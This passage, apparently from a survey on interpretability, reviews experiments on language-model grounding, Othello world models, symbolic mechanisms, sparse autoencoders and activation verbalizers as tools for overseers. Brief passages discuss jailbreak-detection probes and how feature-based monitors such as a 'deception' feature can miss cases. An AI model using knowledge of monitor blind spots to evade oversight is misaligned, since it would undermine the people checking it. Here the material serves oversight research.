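Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro (2023) later narrowed the claim in *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*. They collected almost a million colours with names that people had made up, such as "rotten meat red". The match between activations and colours was generally low, and it fell as the names became more subjective. But the models were surprisingly good at completing comparisons, such as whether "rotten meat red" is darker or lighter than "ripe red pepper". The models had learned how the descriptions relate to each other,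 but a simple map could not turn that knowledge into positions in a colour space.

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a model that was shown what some words refer to could work out what related words refer to. Each prompt contained a few worked examples. For directions, each example was a grid of 0s with a single 1, followed by a word for the position of the 1, such as "north". For colours, each example was three numbers giving the amounts of red, green and blue, followed by the colour's name. The examples covered only part of the domain, so a model might see "north" and "east" and then have to name "south" and "west".

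A model could have memorised some of these links, because the web contains many tables of colour codes. Patel and Pavlick therefore also tested rotated worlds, in which every word had the wrong meaning but the relations between words stayed the same. If "north" meant east, "south" meant west. In random worlds, they shuffled the meanings, which destroyed the relations. The table shows how often GPT-3, the largest model they tested, gave the right word for a concept missing from the examples.

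| Words | True world | Rotated worlds | Random world | Guessing among the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial terms, such as "left" | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | about 0% |

GPT-3 did almost as well in the rotated worlds as in the true one, so memory cannot explain its success. It was still wrong most of the time, even with lenient scoring that accepted "red" for "deep tuscan red". The smaller GPT-2 models did little better than guessing on directions. These models are old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current ones could do, but the rotated world remains a good control for any test whose answers might be online.

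Coelho Mollo and Millière take these results as a sign that language models may learn representations that closely reflect the structure of the world, at least in narrow domains such as spatial relations. But matching structure is not enough to determine what a word refers to. GPT-3's success in the rotated worlds shows that the same relations between direction words fit several different sets of meanings, and that the examples in the prompt determined which set the model used.

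### An internal Othello board

The board game Othello gave researchers a cleaner test because the full state of the game is known at every move. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs between it and another disc of its own colour, so a disc can change colour many times during a game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on transcripts of Othello games. Its vocabulary was 60 moves, such as "A4", and it learned to predict legal next moves. The researchers did not give it the rules or tell it that there was a board. They then trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to classify the square as black, white or empty. According to Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, the probes' error rate was 26.2 per cent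 on an untrained network with random weights and 1.7 per cent on the trained one.

These were nonlinear probes, so they might have computed the board from a record of the moves. Linear probes did much worse, with error rates above 20 per cent, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). To address this doubt, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. The probe plays no part in choosing moves, so the model must have been using the information the probe had detected.

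Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes worked well when they labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of "black" or "white". Edits along those linear directions also changed the predicted moves. The relative labels suit the task because the rules treat the two colours alike. Earlier linear probes had failed because recovering "black" from "mine" depends on whose turn it is, so the answer has to be reversed at every move. This is an exclusive or, which a single weighted sum cannot compute.

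Garg's floor supports the correction. A classifier given who had placed each disc, but ignoring all flips, was right on 80 per cent of squares. The linear probe for black and white was right on only 74 per cent, so its score was no evidence that the model tracked flips. When the labels were "mine" and "yours", the linear probe reached 99 per cent against a floor of 81. An overseer can therefore conclude that a network lacks a concept when it has that concept in another form.

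Yuan and Søgaard repeated the experiment with seven models, including Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the artificially generated games, every model made an illegal next move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When the models predicted two moves in a row, error rates rose to roughly 3 to 6 per cent on the artificial games and over 20 per cent on real ones. Yuan and Søgaard also matched the internal representations of different models with up to 99 per cent accuracy, without specifying which positions corresponded. They present this as a counterexample to Harnad's claim that symbols need a connection to the senses.

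The models keep an accurate and useful record of the board, which would satisfy Armstrong's definition of a symbol for each square. But Harnad asked how symbols come to be about things outside the symbol system. An Othello game consists entirely of moves and rules, so a complete transcript determines the whole board. No description of a street contains everything about it. The models also agree with one another, but they were all trained on the same transcripts, and none received a picture of a board.

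### Separate tokens for a thing and its name

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, studied how a model learns to connect a word with something in its surroundings, and which parts of the model make the connection. They trained models from scratch on CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations with young children. The transcripts include both what people said and notes about the scene, such as "takes book from mother".

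Wu and colleagues gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for scene notes and one for speech. The model received "book" in a note and "book" in speech as two different numbers, and it had to learn any connection between them by predicting the next token in the transcripts.

They tested the connection with 100 common nouns. In one test, a note reports that a child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". The researchers measured how surprised the model was if the next word was "book". They then replaced the book in the note with a toy, or any of the other 98 nouns, and measured the surprise at "book" again. The measure, surprisal, is −log *P*, where *P* is the probability that the model gave to the word. The grounding information gain for a noun *v* is the average difference:

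G(*v*) = (1/*N*) Σ_n (1/*M*) Σ_u [*s*(*v* | scene *n* with *u*) − *s*(*v* | scene *n* with *v*)]

Here *s* is the surprisal of the spoken word, *N* is the number of contexts written for each noun (10), and *M* is the number of wrong nouns *u* (99). If the model gave "book" a probability of 2 per cent after a note about a book and 0.5 per cent after a note about a toy, that pair would contribute log 4, or about 1.39 with natural logarithms. A gain of zero would mean the scene made no difference.

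The gain grew steadily during training in Transformers and Mamba-2 but hardly at all in the LSTM. A Transformer, the design behind most language models, can directly access any earlier token. An LSTM, an older design, processes one token at a time and compresses everything so far into a running memory. Mamba-2, a newer design, also keeps a running memory. The LSTM had no residual connections, which let information skip past a layer, but this alone does not explain the difference because the smallest Mamba-2 model had none either. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the LSTM's inability to retrieve a particular earlier item by its content.

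Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models had merely memorised which tokens occur together. Early in training, the nouns whose two tokens appeared together most often had the largest gains. This correlation later weakened in Transformers and Mamba-2 while the gain continued to rise, which the researchers take as evidence that the models learned more than co-occurrence counts. A less interesting possibility is that the models learned the common pairs first and the rarer pairs then caught up.

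### Switching off the heads

Each layer of a Transformer has several attention heads, each of which assigns a weight to every earlier token and copies information from those tokens to the current position. Wu and colleagues looked for heads that carried information from the scene's "book" to the position just before the spoken "book". They called a head an aggregate head if at least 30 per cent of its saliency, a measure of how much its attention affected the prediction, was on this route. They also identified gather heads, which collect information from earlier tokens into the scene's "book".

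They then switched heads off by setting their outputs to zero. The results below are for a 12-layer Transformer after 20,000 training steps, when each context had an average of 6.7 aggregate heads and 5.8 gather heads.

| Heads switched off | Surprisal | Surprisal with equally many random heads off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.77 | – |
| Aggregate heads | 5.62 | 4.76 |
| Gather heads | 4.69 | 4.79 |

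Switching off the aggregate heads made the right word much harder to predict, whereas switching off random heads in the same layers made no real difference. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the rise in surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62 means the word's probability fell from about 0.85 per cent to 0.36 per cent. The gather heads did not matter here, perhaps because the test sentences were so simple that there was little to gather.

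This is better evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that the model uses the route from scene to word. However, the heads were chosen by saliency, which already measures influence on the prediction, so zeroing them was more likely to have an effect. Zeroing a head also removes everything else it does. A more precise test would replace what the heads carry from "book" with what they carry from "toy" and check whether the model then predicts "toy".

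Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs and conversations about them. An image network called DINOv2 cut each photograph into patches and turned each patch into a list of numbers, which took the place of the scene notes. For the mismatched scenes, an image generator painted over the object and left the rest of the photograph alone. The scene again helped the model to predict the word, though less than before. The researchers now counted a head as an aggregate head if at least 70 or 90 per cent of its image-to-text saliency came from the patches containing the object. After 300,000 steps, the results were:

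| Threshold | Average number of heads | No heads off | Aggregate heads off | Random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 34.2 | 7.69 | 8.96 | 8.11 |
| 90% | 12.7 | 7.69 | 8.40 | 7.87 |

Switching off random heads also does some harm here, so the fair comparison is between the last two columns. With the lower threshold, switching off the aggregate heads causes a rise 0.85 larger than switching off random heads does. With the higher threshold, the difference is 0.53. Early in training, at 20,000 steps, the lower threshold gave almost identical results for aggregate and random heads (9.96 and 9.95).

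A surprisal of 7.69 corresponds to a probability of about 0.05 per cent for the right noun. This low probability does not mean that the model failed to recognise the object, since it may often have given more probability to answers beginning with "a" or "it". But the experiment measures how much the picture helps, and a model could show a clear gain while still being poor at identifying what the picture shows.

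### Binding words to words

In the first version of the experiment, the "environment" consists of words. A person watched a child pick up a book and typed a note, and the model learned to associate a token from the note with one from the speech. Harnad's dictionary learner could do the same with two Chinese dictionaries printed in different scripts. Wu and colleagues grant that these experiments can be viewed as studies of symbol binding, or how symbols connect to one another. On this reading, the heads connect two symbols, and the person who typed the note supplied the connection to the book.

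The photographs come closer to what Harnad had in mind. DINOv2 learned from images without captions, so no words had shaped the numbers it passed to the language model. A chain of causes runs from a horse through the camera, the image network and the attention heads to the word "horse". The model learned the last part of the chain from conversations about the pictures, which resembles the feedback on names in Harnad's own scheme. However, the experiment tests whether the model can name objects in photographs, and Harnad's behavioural test would also require the system to deal with the objects and describe them in new combinations.

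Wu and colleagues found heads with the same pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a full-sized vision-language model, but did not switch them off. They explain that the many image tokens make this computationally demanding, and that information about an object may be stored outside the part of the image that shows it. LLaVA also receives its images through CLIP, which had already learned from captions. Whether these heads serve the same function in such models therefore remains untested. If they do, an overseer could check whether a statement about a pedestrian came from the part of the image showing the pedestrian or from elsewhere, such as an earlier sentence.

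### Variables inside a language model

Harnad also required symbols to combine by rules, and denied that neural networks could meet this condition. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yang, Campbell and colleagues found a mechanism in the language model Llama3-70B that comes close to meeting it. They studied how the model works out an abstract rule from examples. For example, given "lamp, river, lamp" and "spoon, cloud, spoon", the model has to complete "tiger, button" with "tiger", because the pattern is ABA, whatever the words mean.

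Yang and colleagues describe three stages. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads turn each word into a variable that records its relation to the other words, such as A for a word that appears first and is later repeated. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads continue the pattern of variables by predicting that an A comes next. In the later layers, retrieval heads look up which word A stands for in the current example and produce "tiger".

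*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) looked for the first of these stages in a model trained for the purpose. It copied the outputs of individual heads between contexts with different rules, such as ABA and ABB, and found three heads in the first layer whose outputs had the expected effect on the answer. It then checked which tokens these heads attended to, and whether their outputs for the same variable were similar when the words differed. All three kinds of evidence agreed with the findings in large models.

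Yang and colleagues suggest that such mechanisms could help resolve the long debate between symbolic and neural accounts of reasoning. The mechanisms weaken Harnad's claim that networks cannot have the right kind of internal parts, since the variables keep their role when the words change. But they also show how a model could meet one of his two requirements without the other. "A" means only "the word in this position of the pattern", and the mechanism should work equally well with nonsense words, so a model could manipulate symbols by rule without any of them being connected to tigers.

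### Whether networks converge on the same categories

Every probe so far started from a concept that people chose. If networks tended to form the same categories as people, overseers could expect to find most of the concepts they need, and interpreting one model might help them interpret the next. Two hypotheses suggest this could happen.

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis in 2021. He started from the observation that only a small summary of what happens in one place affects distant parts of the world. A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but almost everything about it that matters to someone across the room depends on its temperature, pressure and volume. According to the hypothesis, many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same summaries, including the everyday concepts people use. If this is right, "horse"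 is a category that any capable learner would find useful, rather than one people imposed on the world.

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. It holds that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they differ in design or learn from different kinds of data. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains the idea by treating images, text and brain activity as projections of one underlying reality. The evidence for the hypothesis came from comparing trained models on the same inputs. One measure lists the items that each model treats as most similar to a given item, such as a picture of a horse, and counts how many appear on both lists. The lists overlapped more for more capable models, including when one model handled images and the other text.

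In 2026, Gröger and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that two artefacts had inflated the scores in such comparisons. First, scores rise by chance in wider networks, whose activations contain more numbers. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report only the best match. Two 12-layer models offer 144 chances of a good match, and two 80-layer models offer 6,400. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both artefacts by repeatedly shuffling the items to see what scores would arise by chance.

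After the correction, little evidence remained that the overall arrangement of representations is more similar across larger models, but larger models did match more closely on which items are near neighbours. Two maps could differ in this way if both put York next to Leeds and Lyon next to Geneva, but showed different distances between England and Switzerland. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the models matched on which items were neighbours but not on the distances to them. Gröger and colleagues see this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, and call their weaker version Aristotelian.

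Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can make the larger-scale trend disappear because of how it treats the best match over many layers. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question. The agreement about neighbours is therefore fairly secure, but everything beyond it is disputed.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) raises a different doubt. It compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and found that their representations agreed mostly in the layers that process the input, before the model settles on an answer. Agreement was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. Untrained networks with random weights were even more similar to each other than trained ones, so some of the similarity must come from the networks' shared design. This is a good reason to include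 untrained networks as a baseline in any such comparison, as Li and colleagues did with Othello.

Agreement between models can help an overseer only if it also extends to people. In the signalling games with photographs, the sender and receiver came to agree almost perfectly on which pictures were similar, but they drifted away from the human categories in their input. *Conceptual coherence for concrete categories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a 2023 study of how people and language models organise tools, reptiles and amphibians. The structure in people's answers stayed much the same across tasks, while the structure in a model's answers changed more. Those models are now old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

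*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that even if networks converged perfectly on the same representations, this would not settle what those representations are about. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state switches on for horses and also for cows on a dark night. It might represent horses and sometimes be mistaken, or represent "horse or cow at night" and always be right. If a hundred networks trained on similar photographs all have this state, their agreement fits both descriptions equally well. The paper suggests looking at what a system does with its representations in a task, so an overseer would still have to test each network's "horse" state on cows at night and see what the network does next.

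## Splitting activations into features that can be named

A probe can find a concept only if someone thinks to look for it. A sparse autoencoder instead splits a network's activations into a large set of features without using labels, and people or language models name the features afterwards. Each feature is a direction in activation space, a fixed pattern of numbers that the network can add to an activation in larger or smaller amounts.

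### Why single neurons rarely match concepts

Many of a network's units, or neurons, respond to several unrelated concepts, so the simpler approach of naming each neuron doesn't work well. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic set out in 2022. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

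Suppose that a layer has only two neurons and has to represent three concepts:

| Concept in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1 | 0 |
| Court | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Rain | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neither neuron stands for a single concept, since the first one changes with all three. But the directions are 120 degrees apart, so when only one concept is present, the two numbers together are enough to identify it. If all three are present, their patterns cancel out and leave (0, 0), the same result as if the text had mentioned none of them. Superposition therefore works only if few of the concepts are present at once, which is plausible for language because most sentences are not about horses, courts or rain.

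### What a sparse autoencoder learns

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation into a strength for each feature, and a decoder, which adds the features back together. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form:

x̂ = *b* + Σ_j *z*_j *d*_j

loss = ‖*x* − x̂‖² + λ Σ_j *z*_j

Here *x* is the activation, x̂ is the reconstruction, *d*_j is the direction of feature *j*, *z*_j is its strength, which cannot be negative, and *b* is a constant. The first part of the loss measures the reconstruction error. The second part adds a penalty for every active feature, and λ sets the size of that penalty.

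In the example with two neurons, take *b* as zero and λ as 0.1, and suppose the autoencoder has learned the three directions. A text about a horse produces the activation (1, 0). Setting "horse" to 1 and the others to 0 reproduces it exactly, with a penalty of 0.1. Setting "horse" to 2 and both "court" and "rain" to 1 gives the same result, because the extra amounts cancel out, but the penalty is 0.4. The penalty therefore pushes training toward the simpler description.

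The penalty also distorts the strengths. If "horse" drops to 0.95, the reconstruction error rises to 0.0025 but the penalty falls to 0.095, so the total falls slightly. Newer designs avoid this. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, BatchTopK fixes only the average number, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

The loss has no term for meaning. Researchers hope that the directions that give the sparsest accurate description of the activations are also the ones the network uses.

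### From training to a name

Korznikov and colleagues followed a typical procedure with Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They ran the model on 500 million tokens of web text and trained autoencoders on the activations of its twelfth layer. Each autoencoder had 73,728 features, 32 for every number in the activation. In one common setting, an average of about 160 features were active per token.

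To name a feature, the researchers collected up to 15 passages that activated it most strongly and asked the language model GPT-4o-mini to describe what the passages had in common, such as "math expressions". They then gave a second copy of GPT-4o-mini the description and 100 new passages, half of which activated the feature, and asked it to predict which ones did. The feature's naming score is the share of correct predictions, so a useless description scores about 0.5.

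### The early results

In 2023, two groups, one at Anthropic, applied the method to small language models and found features for things such as DNA sequences and legal terminology. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic scaled it up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use, and OpenAI researchers did the same with GPT-4.

The best-known feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was active on mentions of the bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the autoencoder had learned only from text. When Templeton and colleagues held the feature at ten times its highest normal value and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

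This kind of intervention, known as steering, is better evidence for a feature's name than a list of examples. But forcing a feature far above its normal range only shows how it can affect the model, not how much the model relies on it when writing an ordinary sentence about San Francisco.

### Features that split and features with gaps

Anthropic also found in 2023 that the features an autoencoder learns depend on how many it has room for. A small autoencoder had one feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, while a larger autoencoder had three, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. This feature splitting does little harm if all the parts are easy to find.

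A more serious problem is absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) described in *A is for Absorption*. They tested autoencoders on a concept with known correct answers, the first letter of a word. One feature in Gemma-2-2B appeared to mean "starts with S" and detected such words with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not activate on "short", even though the model could spell the word and a probe could detect its first letter. A separate feature for the word "short" activated instead, and its direction contained a small component of "starts with S".

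To find out which feature the model relied on, the researchers set features to zero and measured how much this hurt the model's ability to name a word's first letter. For the word "short", the "short" feature mattered far more than any other. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from that feature, setting the feature to zero no longer had a significant effect.

The sparsity penalty causes this whenever one concept always implies another. In a toy version with four known features, a general feature is active on 25 per cent of inputs, and a specific one is active on 5 per cent, always alongside the general one. If every direction has length 1 and the two are at right angles, the average penalty for representing them separately is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30, before multiplying by λ. The autoencoder can instead switch off the general feature whenever the specific one is present, and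 point the specific one halfway between the two directions with a strength of √2. The penalty is then 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27, and the reconstruction is still perfect. The autoencoder in the experiment learned this solution with the lower penalty, although it had recovered all four features correctly when they were independent.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in larger and sparser autoencoders. For an overseer, this means a feature named "deception" could respond to most deception but not to a particular kind that has its own feature.

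### No single right number of features

If features were the network's own units, a large enough autoencoder should find all of them, and a larger one should find the same ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), using eight autoencoders for GPT-2 that ranged from 768 to 98,304 features. They moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones and measured the effect on the reconstruction.

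Some features from the larger autoencoder improved the reconstruction when added to the smaller one, which means that the smaller autoencoder had been missing information. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Other features repeated information the smaller autoencoder already had, so adding them made the reconstruction worse until the researchers removed the similar features from the smaller autoencoder.

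Larger autoencoders also combined concepts into single features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. An autoencoder could learn six features and use two for each object, or learn nine combined features, such as "blue square", and use one for each object. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combined features, even though the network has no unit for "blue square".

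To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features from the first. It described each direction with about four of its own 2,304 features. The "Einstein" feature broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini was given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, it picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But the parts leave out a good deal, because the second autoencoder captured only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions.

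Leask and colleagues advise choosing the size that suits the task. A different size would have produced a different list of features, so an overseer should not treat a list as an inventory of the model's concepts.

### Comparisons with probes and prompts

In 2025, several groups asked whether the features were more useful than simpler methods. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline had been on the front page. They trained ordinary probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, and other probes on the autoencoder features that differed most between the two classes. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and tested it on separate data.

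Adding the feature-based probes to the available methods slightly lowered the average result. On average, they did not help when training examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. They beat the ordinary methods on only 2.2 per cent of the tasks. A further test on 60 of the tasks combined features from all the tokens in a text instead of only the last token. This raised the win rate to 19.6 per cent, but it fell to 8.7 per cent once the ordinary probes could also use all the tokens.

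In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a safety task. They wanted to detect harmful intent in prompts, including prompts that used jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) unlike those in the training data. They expected a probe built on a few meaningful features to generalise better than one that used the whole activation. The feature-based probe did worse, while ordinary linear probes worked very well and needed little compute. As a result, the team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

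AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published the same year, tested methods for detecting concepts in Gemma-2 models and for steering the models to write about a chosen concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, followed by further training. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either steering or detection.

These comparisons favour methods that start from a known concept, whereas an autoencoder has to find the concept without labels. They are good evidence that someone who already has labelled examples should train a probe, but weaker evidence about how to find concepts that nobody has thought of yet.

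### Features from random numbers

The naming scores are also open to doubt. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied autoencoders and automated naming to language models with random weights, which have learned nothing, and the scores were about as good as for trained models. Even a random network turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so a feature that responds to "horse" is easy to name whether or not the network has learned anything about horses.

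agarriga, in the blog post *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, takes the result as a sign that automated naming is still poor and expects it to improve as language models write more specific descriptions. That may rescue the features, but it concedes that a high naming score is not evidence of what a network has learned.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. In some versions they fixed each feature's direction at random or kept it near a random starting point, and in another they fixed the pattern that activates each feature. The table gives their main comparison. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. The editing test changes one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and checks whether related facts stay the same.

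| Measure | Fully trained | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Naming score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The baseline that came closest overall was only partly random, since training could turn each direction by up to about 37 degrees. When the directions were fixed, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6, so those two measures do respond to learning. But a high score on any of the measures is weak evidence unless the autoencoder clearly beats such a baseline.

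### Tests with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers have built artificial activations from features they chose. Korznikov and colleagues combined 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 features, the same number as in the data. When all the features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200, even though it explained about 67 per cent of the variance.

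In real models, some features are far more common than others. When the researchers imitated this imbalance, every design explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features and the other three designs recovered 7 to 9 per cent. The recovered features were almost all the most common ones. This is a problem for an overseer, because the features that matter most for safety may well be rare.

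*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used a larger and more realistic set of 16,384 features, some of which tended to occur together or implied one another. Its autoencoders could learn only 4,096 of them. The best design was Matryoshka, which requires the first features to reconstruct the activation by themselves and so encourages them to represent general concepts. When each Matryoshka feature was used to detect the true feature it matched best, the average F1 was about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for ordinary probes trained on labels. The Matryoshka score is much higher than the recovery rates in the other experiment, partly because it measures the quality of the features an autoencoder has learned and excludes most of those it has missed.

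Better reconstruction of the activations doesn't guarantee better features. Matryoshka produced the best features despite reconstructing the activations poorly. A design called Matching Pursuit had the best reconstructions, but its features were poor because it exploited accidental overlaps between directions.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso blame the training methods for the autoencoders' mistakes, because every true feature in these experiments was a direction by construction. That rules out, for these experiments, the common defence that language models may not represent every concept as a direction. Real models may add other difficulties. For example, Leask and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-2 arranges the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can represent.

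### The case for continuing

Defenders of sparse autoencoders argue that the method is mainly useful for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues give two examples from their own work. One feature responded to ungrammatical sentences but often did not match the labels in CoLA, a standard grammar dataset. When the researchers had three language models judge 1,000 CoLA sentences, the majority verdict differed from the label for 25 per cent of them. Another feature separated human from AI-written text fairly well but responded mainly to full stops. The AI texts in that dataset more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. The researchers later used an ordinary probe to find both problems, but they had first found them through the features, which came with descriptions.

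Others hope for better training. *Tree SAE* (2026) proposes learning features in a hierarchy, the structure that causes absorption. Such progress is hard to verify. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four slightly different Matryoshka autoencoders three times each, from different random starting points. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the four designs, and on several measures the best-scoring design changed with each starting point, so a developer could easily adopt a new design because of noise. Scores on two of the standard tests fell as training went on.

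The most ambitious reply is the attribution graph, which traces how features combine to produce an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a model similar to a sparse autoencoder, except that it predicts those parts' outputs instead of rebuilding their activations. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, then kept only the strongest links. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

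This is some of the best evidence that a model uses its features roughly as their names suggest, because the features were active at normal strengths and the change had the specific result that was predicted. But the graph describes a substitute for the model, and the substitute leaves some of the computation unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

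### How a name can fail

A feature's name usually comes from the passages that activate it most strongly, and it may not fit those that activate it weakly. A feature whose top 15 passages all mention the Golden Gate Bridge might respond weakly to any bridge, or to fog. Smith and colleagues found that weak activations often do not seem interpretable. A name can still score well despite this. If a test includes 50 activating and 50 inactive passages, a name that is wrong only about the ten weakest activating passages scores 0.90. An examiner should therefore report separate scores for strong, medium and weak activations.

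The choice of test passages can also make a name impossible to refute. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a hypothetical feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, on about one token in 10,000. A random sample of 100 tokens has a 99 per cent chance of containing neither. A description that mentions only Socrates would then correctly predict that the feature stays off, as would almost any other description.

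Averaging scores over all the features raises a similar problem, because a good average can come mostly from features that rarely contribute much to the total activation. In the autoencoders that Zhang and Wang examined, the ten most frequently active features typically supplied 7.8 per cent of the total activation on an input, and in some cases over 30 per cent. The features that contributed most were also harder to interpret and more often duplicated one another.

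A feature's name can also be inaccurate for kinds of text that weren't used to choose it. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature for "living room" that separated English texts with and without the phrase with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On French translations, the score fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. Another feature identified places in Italy with a score of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

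A model may not use a feature even if the feature's name is accurate. Zhang and Wang point out that use depends on what later layers do with the feature in a particular context. As with a probe, an examiner can test this by changing the feature within its normal range and comparing the effect with that of a random change. If the change has no effect, the model may still use the information that the name describes. For example, the "starts with S" feature is already off on the word "short", so setting it to zero would change nothing. An examiner might conclude that the model does not use the first letter of "short", when it gets the letter from a feature with a different name.

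## Translating activations into sentences

A sparse autoencoder finds features, but they must be named in a separate step. A verbalizer removes that step. It is a language model that receives an activation and writes a description of it, such as "the line will probably end with 'rabbit'". An overseer can read the description without special training, but it may fluently describe something the activation does not contain.

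### Guesses, patches and questions

A language model turns its final layer's activation into words by multiplying it by a fixed matrix, which gives each token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an activation from an earlier layer. If "Texas" scores highest halfway through a question about Dallas, the model may be computing which state Dallas is in. The method relies on a word having the same direction in every layer. That is roughly true near the end of the network but less so in earlier layers, where the top tokens often make no sense.

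Researchers can also patch an activation into a second prompt in place of a word and ask the model to explain that word. Models can do this to some extent without training, but they do it much better after training on examples. Activation oracles, which Karvonen and colleagues described in December 2025, are language models trained to answer questions about an activation, such as what language the text is in.

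The training questions need known answers. One dataset takes activations from conversations that begin with an instruction, for example to invent a paradox about quantum mechanics, and uses the instruction as the answer. The oracle then has to generalise to questions whose answers nobody knows, such as whether the model is lying. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained several oracles with a simple recipe and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by about 10 per cent in either direction. An oracle can also use the question itself to guess an answer. One of these oracles invented an explanation about memorable brand names when asked about a request to bypass electronic locks.

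### The round trip

The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describes activations without needing questions or known answers. Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the method checks whether a description contains enough information to rebuild it. A verbalizer turns the activation into text, and a second model, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. Training reduces the reconstruction error, as in a sparse autoencoder, but the intermediate code is English text.

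The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target, the model under study. The activation replaces the vector of a placeholder in the verbalizer's fixed prompt, and the verbalizer then writes four or five short snippets. The reconstructor keeps only the target's layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the snippets, and a learned linear transformation turns its final activation into a reconstruction of the original.

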